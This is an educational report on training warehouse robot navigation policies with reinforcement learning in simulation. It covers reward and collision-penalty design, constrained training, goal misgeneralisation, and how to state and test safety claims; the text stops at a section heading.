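# Designing simulation-trained robot navigation tasks and evaluations for safety claims

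## How does a robot learn to navigate in simulation, and what is a safety claim?

Mobile robots that carry goods through warehouses, factories and hospitals have to navigate, which means getting from one place to another without hitting anything. For decades engineers programmed navigation by hand. A growing number of robots instead use a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards actions that score well. Most of this training takes place in a simulator, a program that imitates the robot, its sensors and its surroundings. Developers then test the network, partly in simulation and partly on a physical robot, and somebody has to decide whether the tests show that the robot is safe enough to use. "Safe enough" can stand for several claims, and a test that supports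 one of them may be irrelevant to another.

The running example is a warehouse robot, a low wheeled vehicle with a laser scanner that receives goals such as a packing station and drives to them among racks, pallets and people. The scanner, or lidar, sends out beams and measures the distance to the first surface each beam meets. This robot is invented, but Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, tested learned driving on a similar warehouse vehicle, the iw.hub from Idealworks. The training figures below come from Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, who trained a small lidar robot in simulated mazes, corridors, open floors and warehouses.

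### One training step

The policy is the learned function that turns sensor readings and goal information into motion commands. An episode is one attempt to drive from a start to a goal, and it ends when the robot arrives, collides or runs out of time. During an episode, the same loop runs every tenth of a second of simulated time.

The simulator first computes the observation, which is what the robot's sensors would deliver at that moment. Jestel and colleagues used 1,200 distances spread over 270 degrees, plus the direction and distance to the goal, the robot's velocity and the previous command. The policy turns these numbers into an action, which consists of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. A vehicle with two driven wheels, like the iw.hub, has no sideways speed. During training, the policy outputs a mean and a spread around it, and the program draws the actual command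 at random from that distribution so that the robot keeps trying slight variations. The simulator then moves the robot forward by 0.1 seconds and checks for contact with walls and obstacles.

The robot then receives a reward, a single number that rises when the robot makes progress towards the goal or reaches it, and falls when the robot is close to obstacles, changes commands abruptly or collides. The relative sizes of these rewards and penalties strongly affect how the robot learns to drive. The episode times out after 512 steps, or 51.2 seconds, if nothing else has ended it.

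The network changes only after a batch of such steps. Jestel and colleagues ran 4,096 simulations side by side and updated the policy after 64 steps in each, so one batch held about 262,000 steps. Training took 100 million steps in total, or about 380 batches. A single robot would have to drive non-stop for 116 days to take that many steps.

The update rule was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for this kind of training. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and adjusting the network to make commands that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to remove any gain from moving a command's probability far from its old value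 (by more than 20%, for example), which discourages destructively large changes from a single batch.

### The decision process behind it

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s_t, a_t)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, state the aim of training in the usual way. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step, training searches for the policy that maximises

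$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, which Jestel and colleagues used, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over episodes, so a policy can score well while still colliding occasionally. The formula does not limit the collision rate, which is the share of episodes with a collision.

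"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains why this can fail for a robot with a limited field of view. The full state of the warehouse would include the position and velocity of every person and pallet, but the scanner measures only distances to the nearest surfaces. An empty aisle and an aisle with someone standing just round the corner can produce the same scan, and the policy will then respond to both in the same way. A single scan also shows where a visible person is, but not how fast they are moving.

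The appropriate model is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an ordinary Markov decision process plus a set of possible observations and a sensor model that links each state to an observation. If the sensors captured the whole state perfectly, it would reduce to the ordinary kind.

Designers compensate by giving the policy some recent history. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) stacks several successive scans so that the policy can infer how fast pedestrians are moving, and Xu and colleagues supply two seconds of history. Jestel and colleagues raised the success rate in simulated mazes from 70.3% to 81.0% by using a network with built-in memory, since a robot that doesn't remember a dead end can drive into it again. History does not help with a person the sensor's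 beams have not yet reached.

### What the policy replaces, and why it trains in a simulator

In a conventional navigation stack, the robot locates itself on a stored map, a route planner computes a path across that map, and a local planner follows the path while steering round whatever the sensors detect. Nav2, the usual navigation software for robots that run the Robot Operating System, works this way. Abi Hana and colleagues describe such stacks as dependable in the conditions they were engineered for but laborious to extend, because safety margins, speed limits, cost weights and recovery manoeuvres all interact and must be tuned again for each new robot shape or site. With a learned policy, that labour goes into generating data and training instead.

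In practice the policy often replaces only the local planner. The policies that Abi Hana and colleagues tested never reached a distant goal behind an obstruction in simulation when used alone, but with a route planner supplying the path, the best of them reached the goal in every real trial. Jestel and colleagues also found that giving the policy the directions of the next few half-metre segments of a planned route raised its average success rate from 90.2% to 98.9%.

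Conventional navigation software can also outperform a learned policy. In the real Idealworks test centre, the production stack reached every goal without a collision, while the best learned policy averaged 91.7% over four scenarios. The comparison was uneven, because the stack had a map and lidar and the policy had one camera. Jestel and colleagues report an advantage for learning at higher speeds, where a hand-written path follower fell from 96.8% success at 1 metre per second to 24.9% at 2. But that follower was much simpler than a production stack, and it held its speed fixed, so it could not brake for tight passages.

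For a safety argument, the bigger difference is how much an engineer can inspect. A conventional local planner uses an explicit grid of occupied space. The policy that Abi Hana and colleagues tested converts camera images directly into velocity commands, and none of its outputs show where it registers obstacles. The safety case for such a policy therefore has to rely heavily on tests of its behaviour.

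Most of those tests take place in simulation, as does the training. An untrained policy issues more or less random commands, and it can learn from the collision penalty only after it has hit something. Silveira, Marshall and Givigi (2025), in *A Simulation Pipeline to Facilitate Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning Applications*, note that training this way on hardware is slow and costly, and that the robot may damage itself or its surroundings. Simulated failures damage nothing, and simulated time can run faster than real time. El-Hariry, Richard and colleagues (2025), in *NavBench*, trained policies for simple driving tasks without obstacles in about 15 minutes each on one graphics card. A simulator can also repeat an experiment exactly, which Aljalbout and colleagues call impossible with physical robots.

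The price is inaccuracy. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) lists motors, contacts, delays and camera images among the things that simulators get wrong. Three terms recur in this connection:

- The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in the simulator and on the physical robot. (Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap, and reserve "reality gap" for differences between the two environments themselves.)
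- Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's physics, sensors or appearance during training so that the policy tolerates differences.
- A digital twin is a simulated copy of one particular real place, such as the model of the Idealworks test centre in which Abi Hana and colleagues trained two of their policies.

### The parts of a safety claim

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a simulated lidar robot that learned by reinforcement learning to visit numbered tiles around a circular room. The paper's first safety requirement for the robot is "zero collisions with infrastructure during navigation cycles". This gives an event (a collision with infrastructure) and a bound (zero), which are two of the five parts a complete safety claim needs.

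A safety claim has to name the event to be avoided. "Collisions with infrastructure" leaves out people, and the definition of "collision" also varies. Salimpour, Peña-Queralta and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning*, counted a collision and ended the training episode once the robot came within 25 centimetres of an obstacle. In the simulator that Hodge and colleagues used, hitting an obstacle reduces the reward but does not end the episode, so a run can count as a success despite several collisions. For the warehouse robot, brushing a pallet and striking a person's ankle should be covered by separate claims.

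A safety claim also has operating conditions, which are the places, speeds, obstacles, people, light and floors it is meant to cover. Standards call these the operational design domain. A claim about dry floors at 1 metre per second does not apply to a wet loading bay at 2 metres per second.

The third part is the rate or bound. Zero is an awkward choice because tests can refute it but never establish it. Hodge and colleagues' top-level argument uses a weaker bound, a collision risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A rate also needs a unit, such as collisions per episode or per day. At one collision per 1,000 episodes, a robot that makes 200 trips a day would have a collision about every five days.

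Confidence in that number depends on the amount of testing. Salimpour and colleagues recorded ten successes in ten trials in two of their four real-world set-ups. A robot that fails one trip in ten would still succeed in all ten trials about a third of the time.

Finally, the claim must identify the system it covers, which may be the policy alone or the whole robot. The iw.hub has a safety-rated laser scanner that can halt the robot independently of the policy, which is called a protective stop. On a route full of static obstacles, the weakest policy in Abi Hana and colleagues' test triggered about 20 such stops per trial. The collision counts from those trials therefore measure the policy and scanner together. The same applies when Xu and colleagues turn on their optional "safety shield", conventional code that corrects velocity commands likely to cause a collision.

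### Four kinds of claim

Claims about simulation-trained robots differ most in where they are supposed to hold and what evidence could support them. The table sorts them into four kinds, which are this report's own and not from a standard. In the examples, a layout is one arrangement of walls and obstacles. A held-out layout is one that the developers used only for testing. A procedural generator is a program that produces new layouts from rules and random numbers.

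| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison claim | One policy is safer than another under stated tests | On the same 1,000 held-out layouts, the new policy collides in fewer episodes than the old one. |
| Simulation-rate claim | The collision rate is below a stated value for episodes drawn from a stated simulator | In layouts from the warehouse generator, with simulated people walking at up to 1.6 m/s, the policy collides in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes, with 95% confidence. |
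| Real-world-rate claim | The collision rate is below a stated value under stated real operating conditions | In this warehouse, on day shifts and at up to 1.5 m/s, the whole robot touches a person on fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 trips, with 95% confidence. |
| Conditional guarantee | A proved result holds whenever listed assumptions about robot, sensors and surroundings are true | If the scanner reports every person within 5 m, the robot brakes as specified and nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s, the robot will be at a standstill before anyone reaches it. |

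Evidence for one kind of claim does not automatically support another. Abi Hana and colleagues tested two policies with the same static obstacles in a digital twin, where they succeeded in 72.0% and 71.0% of trials. In the real building, the success rates were 54.8% and 83.3% over about 30 trials each. They caution that the simulated and real percentages are not directly comparable, because the twin was only a close copy and varied the starting conditions more widely. Still, the simulated results gave no reason to prefer the policy that did far better in the real building.

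### Why "98% success" is not yet a safety claim

Suppose the developers of the warehouse robot announce a success rate of 98%. Success usually means reaching the goal without a collision or a timeout, so in the other 2% of runs the robot may have stood harmlessly in front of a pallet until time ran out, or it may have driven into the pallet. Some definitions leave out collisions. In their obstacle-free tasks, El-Hariry and colleagues count a success when the robot gets close enough to its target in time.

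In Jestel and colleagues' results, the split between collisions and timeouts varied widely across policies. One policy succeeded in 98.7% of episodes on open floors with scattered obstacles, and practically all its failures were collisions, which occurred in 1.3% of episodes. Another, in irregular corridors, succeeded in only 96.9% of episodes but collided in just 0.7%, and its failures were mostly timeouts. For their best policy, with 98.9% success, they do not report collisions and timeouts separately, so its average collision rate could be between zero and 1.1%. On the real iw.hub, among static obstacles, the more successful policy (83.3%) had some collisions, while the less successful one (54.8%) had none.

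Counting collisions would specify which event the claim is about, but the developers would still have to state the layouts, the speeds, the number of trials, and whether a safety scanner was active. With those details, a figure like Jestel and colleagues' could become a simulation-rate claim about episodes from their four generators at up to 3 metres per second. No people walk through those simulated layouts, so the claim would not cover the people in the warehouse.

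## How do goals and collision penalties shape what the robot learns?

Developers choose how the simulator sets the robot's start and goal positions for each training episode, and how much the reward function penalizes each collision. Training fits the policy to these choices, including any made for convenience.

### Where episodes start and end

*Guidance, Navigation, and Control Techniques for Service Robotics* (Ali, 2026) describes a typical set of sampling rules, used to train a Jackal, a small four-wheeled research robot, in simulated worlds of 16 by 16 metres. For each episode, the program picks a random initial heading and random start and goal points, redrawing both points until they are 8 to 11 metres apart and each is at least 1.7 metres from the nearest obstacle. The robot counts as having arrived once it is within 0.5 metres of the goal.

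The minimum distance removes episodes that start with the robot almost at its goal, and the clearance rule stops the program from placing the robot inside an obstacle. But the rule also removes every goal near a wall or shelf. Packing stations usually stand against something, so a warehouse robot trained under this rule would never practise pulling up to one. Ali's policy failed on a test route with a long wall directly behind the goal, and Ali attributes the failure to the lack of such layouts in training.

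Clearance does not guarantee that a route exists, since a point in the middle of a sealed room can be far from every wall. A program can check for a route with a graph search. It divides the floor into cells, rules out those where the robot would not fit, and searches outwards from the start through the remaining cells until it reaches the goal or has no reachable cells left. Without this check, some failures are caused by the layout generator rather than the policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used some test mazes that have no solution, so even a perfect policy could not get a full score on them.

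Half a metre is a common goal radius. *StratMamba* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a four-legged robot, and *Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cross-Domain Navigation* (Santra, Robbins and Yoshida, 2025) uses it for a farm rover 1.89 metres long. All three definitions count the robot as arrived as soon as it enters the circle, whatever its speed. A policy trained this way gains nothing by braking, because the episode ends before braking would matter. At 1.5 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second squared, the warehouse robot needs 1.1 metres to stop. If it began braking at the edge of the circle, it would stop about 0.6 metres beyond the packing station's marked position. A stricter rule could require the robot to stay inside the circle for a second at less than, say, 0.05 metres per second.

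### One fixed trip or many random ones

Some developers use the same start and goal every time. Wu and colleagues compared four kinds of network in simulation, after training them in layouts with randomly sized and placed boxes. Every test episode started at the origin, with the goal at (8, 8) and moving obstacles in between. Using a fixed start and goal makes the comparison fair, since every network faces the same distance and time limit. But the results cover only one diagonal trip of 11.3 metres, so they don't show how the networks would handle a goal behind the robot or one 30 metres away.

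Using a fixed start and goal in training is riskier, because the policy may learn the trip instead of learning to navigate. Ali tested this by comparing two policies. One trained in 16 worlds with random starts and goals. The other, from an earlier project, trained in 300 smaller worlds, each 4.5 metres square, with a fixed start and goal. Ali then gave both policies a route planner and sent them along ten routes through an unfamiliar maze-like world. The policy trained with varied goals reached eight of the ten goals, including all three that the other policy reached.

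Ali concludes that varied starts and goals help more than additional static scenarios. The experiment suggests this but can't isolate the cause, because the two sets of worlds also differed in size and in how narrow their passages were. Ali accepts that the result can't be attributed entirely to the random goals. Each policy also drove each route only once, and results from single runs were unstable. The better policy first collided nine times over the ten routes. When Ali repeated the routes with the same policy and planner but looser time and distance limits, it reached nine goals and had no collisions.

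### Learning the place instead of the goal

Better-controlled evidence comes from video games and mazes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program-generated levels varied widely in layout, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random positions after training, the character still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

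Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. A simulated mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation: the policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward function was correct, but during training the mouse earned the same reward whether it had learned to go to the cheese or to the corner, so the reward did not favour the intended goal.

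Their formal definition compares two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the probability of that path if something is pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability under fixed rules of behaviour that have no goal. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average,

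$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to a path that led to the goal's old position, but only 7% to the path of a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting position changed. According to the paper, the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for a robot the practical evidence is where it ends up.

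Mazes required more varied training than CoinRun. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the policy to find them anywhere. In the maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training mazes in which the cheese was away from the corner, and ordinary training failed until that share reached about 10%.

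Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training can fail when the intended goal and the accidental one require different behaviour in only a small share $\alpha$ of training layouts. If the total reward per episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the accidental goal earns, on average, at most $\alpha$ less than the best possible policy. Real training stops at a policy whose average reward is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the wrong policy can fall inside that margin, and training may settle on it.

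Their remedy is to estimate the policy's regret on each layout and train more often on layouts with high regret, instead of sampling layouts at a fixed rate. Regret is the best achievable score minus the score the policy actually gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so those mazes come up more often. In the corner experiment, all the regret-based methods worked even when only 1% of the underlying mazes separated the two goals. But they need a good estimate of the best achievable score, and in a harder task with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor. *CoinRun* (2023) instead has the policy keep learning in the changed levels without receiving any reward information there.

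Retraining a policy for a new site may not remove the preferences it learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 policies to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them on one target first and then on another. They then offered each policy pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, and a simple ranking of the objects predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their maze test, where a policy trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume which cue a policy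 will learn.

All these policies had to find their goal in an image or on a grid. The warehouse robot may be less prone to this problem because it receives the direction and distance to its goal as numbers, which are an easy cue to learn. The risk remains if other cues predict the route equally well. For example, if every training goal was a packing station at the end of an aisle, a policy that simply drove to the end of the aisle would have earned full reward.

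A suitable test keeps the layout and start fixed and moves only the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with 122 cheese positions in a single maze, which gave them a map of where the policy succeeded. For the warehouse robot, the testers would put goals halfway along aisles, beside racks and behind the start, while leaving the packing stations where they were. They would count three outcomes separately:

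- The robot stops at the goal it was given.
- It drives to a packing station instead.
- It gets stuck or collides.

Without the stopping rule, a robot that drives through its assigned goal on the way to the packing station would count as a success. Langosco and colleagues accounted for such accidental successes by measuring how often a character ran into an invisible coin.

Collision counts alone would not reveal this fault, since a robot can drive to the wrong place without touching anything. Doing so could still be unsafe, for example if the wrong place is a warehouse aisle closed to robots because people are working there.

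### The price of a collision

Rewards also determine how much collision risk a policy will accept to save time. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.02 for every step. It can take a tight 50-step route past some pallets, with collision probability $p$, or a safe 150-step route round them. If both routes are charged their step costs in full, the average scores are

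$$\text{risky: } 10(1-p) - 10p - 1 = 9 - 20p, \qquad \text{safe: } 10 - 3 = 7.$$

The risky route scores better whenever $p$ is below 10%. In general, with a goal reward $G$, a collision penalty $P$, a step cost $c$ and a saving of $\Delta N$ steps, the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{c\,\Delta N}{G + P}.$$

Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to 2/110, or about 1.8%. (A collision that ends the episode early also saves some step costs, which raises these thresholds slightly.)

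Discounting makes the policy much more tolerant of risk. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Jestel and colleagues used, a goal reward 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its value, while one 150 steps away keeps only 22%, so the slower, safe route loses most of its reward. The last column assumes that any collision happens at the end of the risky route.

| Collision penalty | Risky route wins below, without discounting | Risky route wins below, with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
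|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 38% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.75% |

If the collision penalty is very large, training can settle on standing still, because the policy collides often early on. A robot that never moves loses 10.24 points if the episode times out after 512 steps. With a penalty of 100, attempting the 50-step route scores worse on average than standing still if the robot collides in more than about 17% of attempts. With a penalty of 10, attempting the route is better unless the robot collides in more than 96% of attempts.

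A penalty also cannot produce very low collision rates by itself. For the safe route to score higher than a route with a one-in-a-million collision risk, the undiscounted penalty would have to be about 2 million points. A training run of 100 million steps contains about 2 million episodes of 50 steps, so it would include roughly two such collisions, which is too few for the policy to learn from.

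Published rewards vary widely in their penalties. Ali's robot gains 20 points for success and loses 10 for a failed episode, 1 for a collision and 0.1 for each step. If the episode continues after a collision, the robot loses as many points for hitting something as for taking ten extra steps. Santra and colleagues also give 20 points for success, but deduct only 1 when the rover detects an obstacle and 2 when an episode fails. During training, their rover sometimes repeatedly drove into the same obstacle before the penalties changed its route.

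What the robot learns also depends on how the collision penalty compares with the timeout penalty. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a crash and a timeout both carry a penalty of 0.2, while a success brings a reward between 0 and 1 depending on speed. If a robot is about to run out of time, squeezing through a gap with a 95% chance of a crash then scores better on average than waiting, because a crash is penalized no more than a timeout and the other 5% may bring a reward.

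Gu and colleagues used this reward to tune eight parameters of a hand-written program, not to train a neural network. On 100 difficult simulated courses, their program crashed in 10.0% of runs and timed out in 1.7%. A learned policy without a route planner crashed in 7.7% and timed out in 21.0%. One would expect this pattern if crashes lowered the reward no more than timeouts did, but the reward may not be the cause, since the program was designed specifically to get robots out of dead ends.

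### Setting a limit instead of a price

With a penalty, the designer chooses a price and finds out later what collision rate it produces. A constrained Markov decision process turns this round. It adds a cost $C_t$ to the ordinary decision process, separate from the reward, and a limit $d$. In the version that Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, use for a simulated drone, training searches for the policy that solves

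$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} C_t\right] \le d.$$

The cost is 1 for a collision or a serious boundary violation, plus a smaller amount that applies within a set distance of an obstacle and grows as the drone gets closer. To enforce the limit, the program multiplies the cost by a number $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. After each batch, it raises $\lambda$ if the average cost was above the limit and lowers it if the average was below, which adjusts the collision penalty until the policy meets the limit.

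This approach became a standard research topic with Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Its simulated robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes while staying out of circular hazard zones on the floor and, in some tasks, avoiding fragile vases or moving objects. A step that breaks a safety rule typically adds 1 to the episode's cost, and the paper's experiments allowed an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Simple methods with a Lagrange multiplier kept to this limit more reliably than constrained policy optimization, a more elaborate algorithm. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji et al., 2023) extended the benchmark with multi-robot tasks, tasks that give only camera images as input, and a library of 16 algorithms.

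Zhang and colleagues tested a constrained training method on a drone flying through a simulated forest, 40 metres square, with 100, 200 or 300 obstacles. Adding the constraint raised the success rate from 86.7% to 96.9% in the sparsest forest and from 66.4% to 86.7% in the densest. Starting the training in sparse forests raised the rate in the densest forest further, to 94.5%. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test episodes per forest, or a multiple of that. The constraint helped the drone to reach its goal, but the paper gives neither the collision rates nor the value of the limit, so readers can't tell whether training met the limit.

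A policy can meet its limit and still collide, because the limit applies to an average across episodes. In Safety Gym, a robot complies if it spends 25 steps of every episode inside a hazard zone, or if it stays out of the zones for nine episodes and spends 250 steps inside them in the tenth.

Limits per step can be especially misleading because a small number can allow many collisions. Suppose episodes last 500 steps, a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and near misses have no cost. An average cost limit of 0.001 per step allows a total cost of 0.5 per episode, so half of all episodes may end in a collision. To allow one collision in 1,000 episodes, the limit would have to be 0.000002. Adding a cost for near misses, as Zhang and colleagues do, makes the average even harder to interpret, since many close passes and a few collisions can produce the same value.

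Constraints make the trade-off explicit, which is why Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for separating safety requirements from the reward. A penalty of 10 can't be interpreted as a level of safety without working out the route lengths, step costs and discounting, and the interpretation changes whenever one of these does. If the cost counts only collisions and the limit applies per episode, the limit is a collision rate. The warehouse's safety engineer can then object that one collision in 1,000 trips is too many, and the developers can check the trained policy against the limit.

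The limit is only a training target, so the trained policy still has to be checked against it. Among the method's unsolved problems, Zhang and colleagues list errors in the estimated cost and sensitivity to how the multiplier is updated. Even if training meets the limit exactly, it does so only for the starts, goals and layouts in the training simulator, so a simulation-rate claim would still need a separate test on held-out layouts. If collisions with people must not happen at all, no setting of $d$ will be enough, and the robot will need protection that works independently of the policy.

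## How do training obstacles limit where the robot can be trusted?

A policy that meets its collision limit in training has done so only among the obstacles in its simulator. Jestel and colleagues measured how much this matters by training the same network on four kinds of layout and testing each policy on all four.

### Four layout generators

Each kind of layout comes from its own procedural generator, which fills a square floor 10 to 20 metres across:

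- The sparse generator scatters circles and polygons over an open floor, with a minimum distance between them.
- The maze generator builds a maze with exactly one route between any two points, then removes some walls to create loops and reduce the number of dead ends.
- The graph generator connects random points into a network and widens the connections into corridors, which meet at irregular angles.
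- The Wave Function Collapse (WFC) generator lays tiles on a grid according to rules about which tiles may be neighbours. Its four presets produce scattered obstacles, labyrinths, caverns and warehouses.

Jestel and colleagues trained four specialist policies on one generator each, and a fifth policy on all four in equal shares. They trained each policy three times from different random starting values to see how much the results depended on chance. They tested every version on 1,000 maps per generator, so each figure in the four middle columns below averages 3,000 episodes. In each cell, the first number is the success rate and the second is the collision rate, both in per cent. The remaining episodes timed out.

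| Trained on | Sparse maps | Mazes | Graph maps | WFC maps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 / 0.5 | 3.3 / 96.7 | 49.6 / 50.3 | 50.5 / 49.3 | 50.7 / 49.2 |
| Maze | 84.6 / 9.4 | 75.1 / 2.8 | 65.5 / 5.0 | 41.9 / 17.4 | 66.8 / 8.7 |
| Graph | 93.6 / 6.4 | 50.9 / 29.0 | 96.9 / 0.7 | 80.4 / 12.6 | 80.5 / 12.2 |
| WFC | 98.7 / 1.3 | 58.9 / 18.9 | 93.5 / 3.9 | 93.4 / 1.7 | 86.1 / 6.4 |
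| All four | 99.1 / 0.9 | 76.7 / 4.2 | 97.0 / 1.0 | 93.2 / 2.9 | 91.5 / 2.2 |

The sparse specialist is nearly perfect on open floors but useless in mazes. Among scattered obstacles, a robot can head for its goal and swerve around whatever is in the way. In a maze, a wall usually stands between the robot and its goal, and this policy drove straight at the wall.

Training on harder layouts did not make the robot safe on easier ones. On open floors, the maze specialist had the lowest success rate of the five policies. It had learned to drive at a speed that suits corridors, and without walls nearby it overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out. On WFC maps, it succeeded less often than the sparse specialist, which had trained without walls, although the maze specialist collided much less.

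The combined policy has the best average. All five policies trained for the same number of steps, so it practised on each kind of layout only about a quarter as much as the specialist did. Even so, its success rates matched or slightly exceeded the specialists' on their own maps, or fell short by less than half a percentage point. But it collided more often than the specialist on all four generators, for example in 2.9% of WFC episodes against 1.7%. Luck may explain some of these differences, since each policy had only three training runs. Still, the specialists' lower collision rates are a reason for developers to consider one if a warehouse's layout will never change much, and success rates alone would not show this.

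The combined policy's average collision rate of 2.2% was measured in simulation, with the four generators weighted equally. At a site that resembled the mazes, the rate would be closer to 4.2%. The experiment does not show how the policy would perform in a fifth kind of layout, because its training included all four kinds used in the test. A stricter test would train the policy on three generators and test it on the fourth.

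In *RangeNav*, Foo, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a four-legged robot with wheels in generated mazes, pillar fields, stairs and pits, then tested it in unfamiliar kinds of places. The robot reached the goal in 95.5% of episodes in the types of environment used for training, but averaged 73.2% across four more realistic simulated scenes, including a city centre and a market. Its lowest success rate in these scenes was 51.6%, on uneven outdoor terrain.

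### What a route planner adds

Mazes remained the hardest layouts even for the combined policy, which timed out in 19.1% of them. The policy received the direction of the goal but no information about the route, and its reward in this experiment rose whenever the straight-line distance to the goal fell. Backing out of a dead end therefore lowered the reward before raising it.

Directions from a route planner raised the average success rate to 98.9%. Jestel and colleagues found the largest gain in mazes, where success rose from 70.3% to 98.8%. They found no further gain from also adding memory to the network.

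In training, the planner's map was drawn from the same geometry the robot drove through, so the suggested route was always open. In a warehouse, if somebody leaves a pallet in an aisle after the robot has made its map, the suggested route may run through the pallet, and the policy was never trained to deviate from a suggested route.

In Jestel and colleagues' comparison, the conventional controller, a fixed-speed path follower, tracked the same kind of route. At 1 metre per second, its success rate was 96.8%, higher than that of the learned policy without route information. The rate fell to 61.7% at 1.5 metres per second and 24.9% at 2 metres per second. At that highest speed, the controller got through only 0.8% of the mazes. The learned policies could drive at up to 3 metres per second because they slowed down before tight passages. The claim that the learned policy is safer than the conventional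 controller is therefore well supported at 2 metres per second, but at 1 metre per second it depends on whether the policy gets route information.

Jestel and colleagues also tested three of the policies on a real robot in a maze-like course, without retraining. The sparse specialist hit the dividing wall. The combined policy drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal. A policy with memory explored two dead ends and then found the way. In a cluttered open arena, the combined policy reached its goal among tables, traffic cones and footballs, none of which had appeared in training. The failures match those seen in simulation, but these runs are demonstrations, and the group reports no real-world success or collision rates.

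### When the right action is to stop

All four generators guarantee that the robot can get from its start to its goal. This keeps the scoring fair but removes every episode in which the robot should give up.

In the reward that Jestel and colleagues used, a timeout neither earns nor loses points. But every goal in training is reachable, so a robot that stands still always misses a reward it could have earned, and training therefore favours policies that keep trying. In a real warehouse, a fallen load can block an aisle completely. The robot should then stop at a distance and report the blockage, which the policy was not trained to do and may not have a command for. It might instead wait, circle or try to squeeze past, and the published success rates don't show which.

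Developers could include some blocked layouts in training, reward the robot for stopping and reporting, and score these episodes separately. They could also add a separate program that detects when the policy is stuck. *InFeR* (2025) does this for policies that navigate by camera. In one real trial, the robot received a goal behind a glass door. It tried several directions, found them all blocked, then stopped and asked for help. The system detected the unreachable goals in every trial of this type and handled 95% of them correctly.

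With either approach, the robot may make the opposite error of giving up too readily and blocking an aisle it could have driven through. The test therefore needs narrow but passable gaps as well as closed ones.

### Narrow gaps, dense clutter and the number of maps

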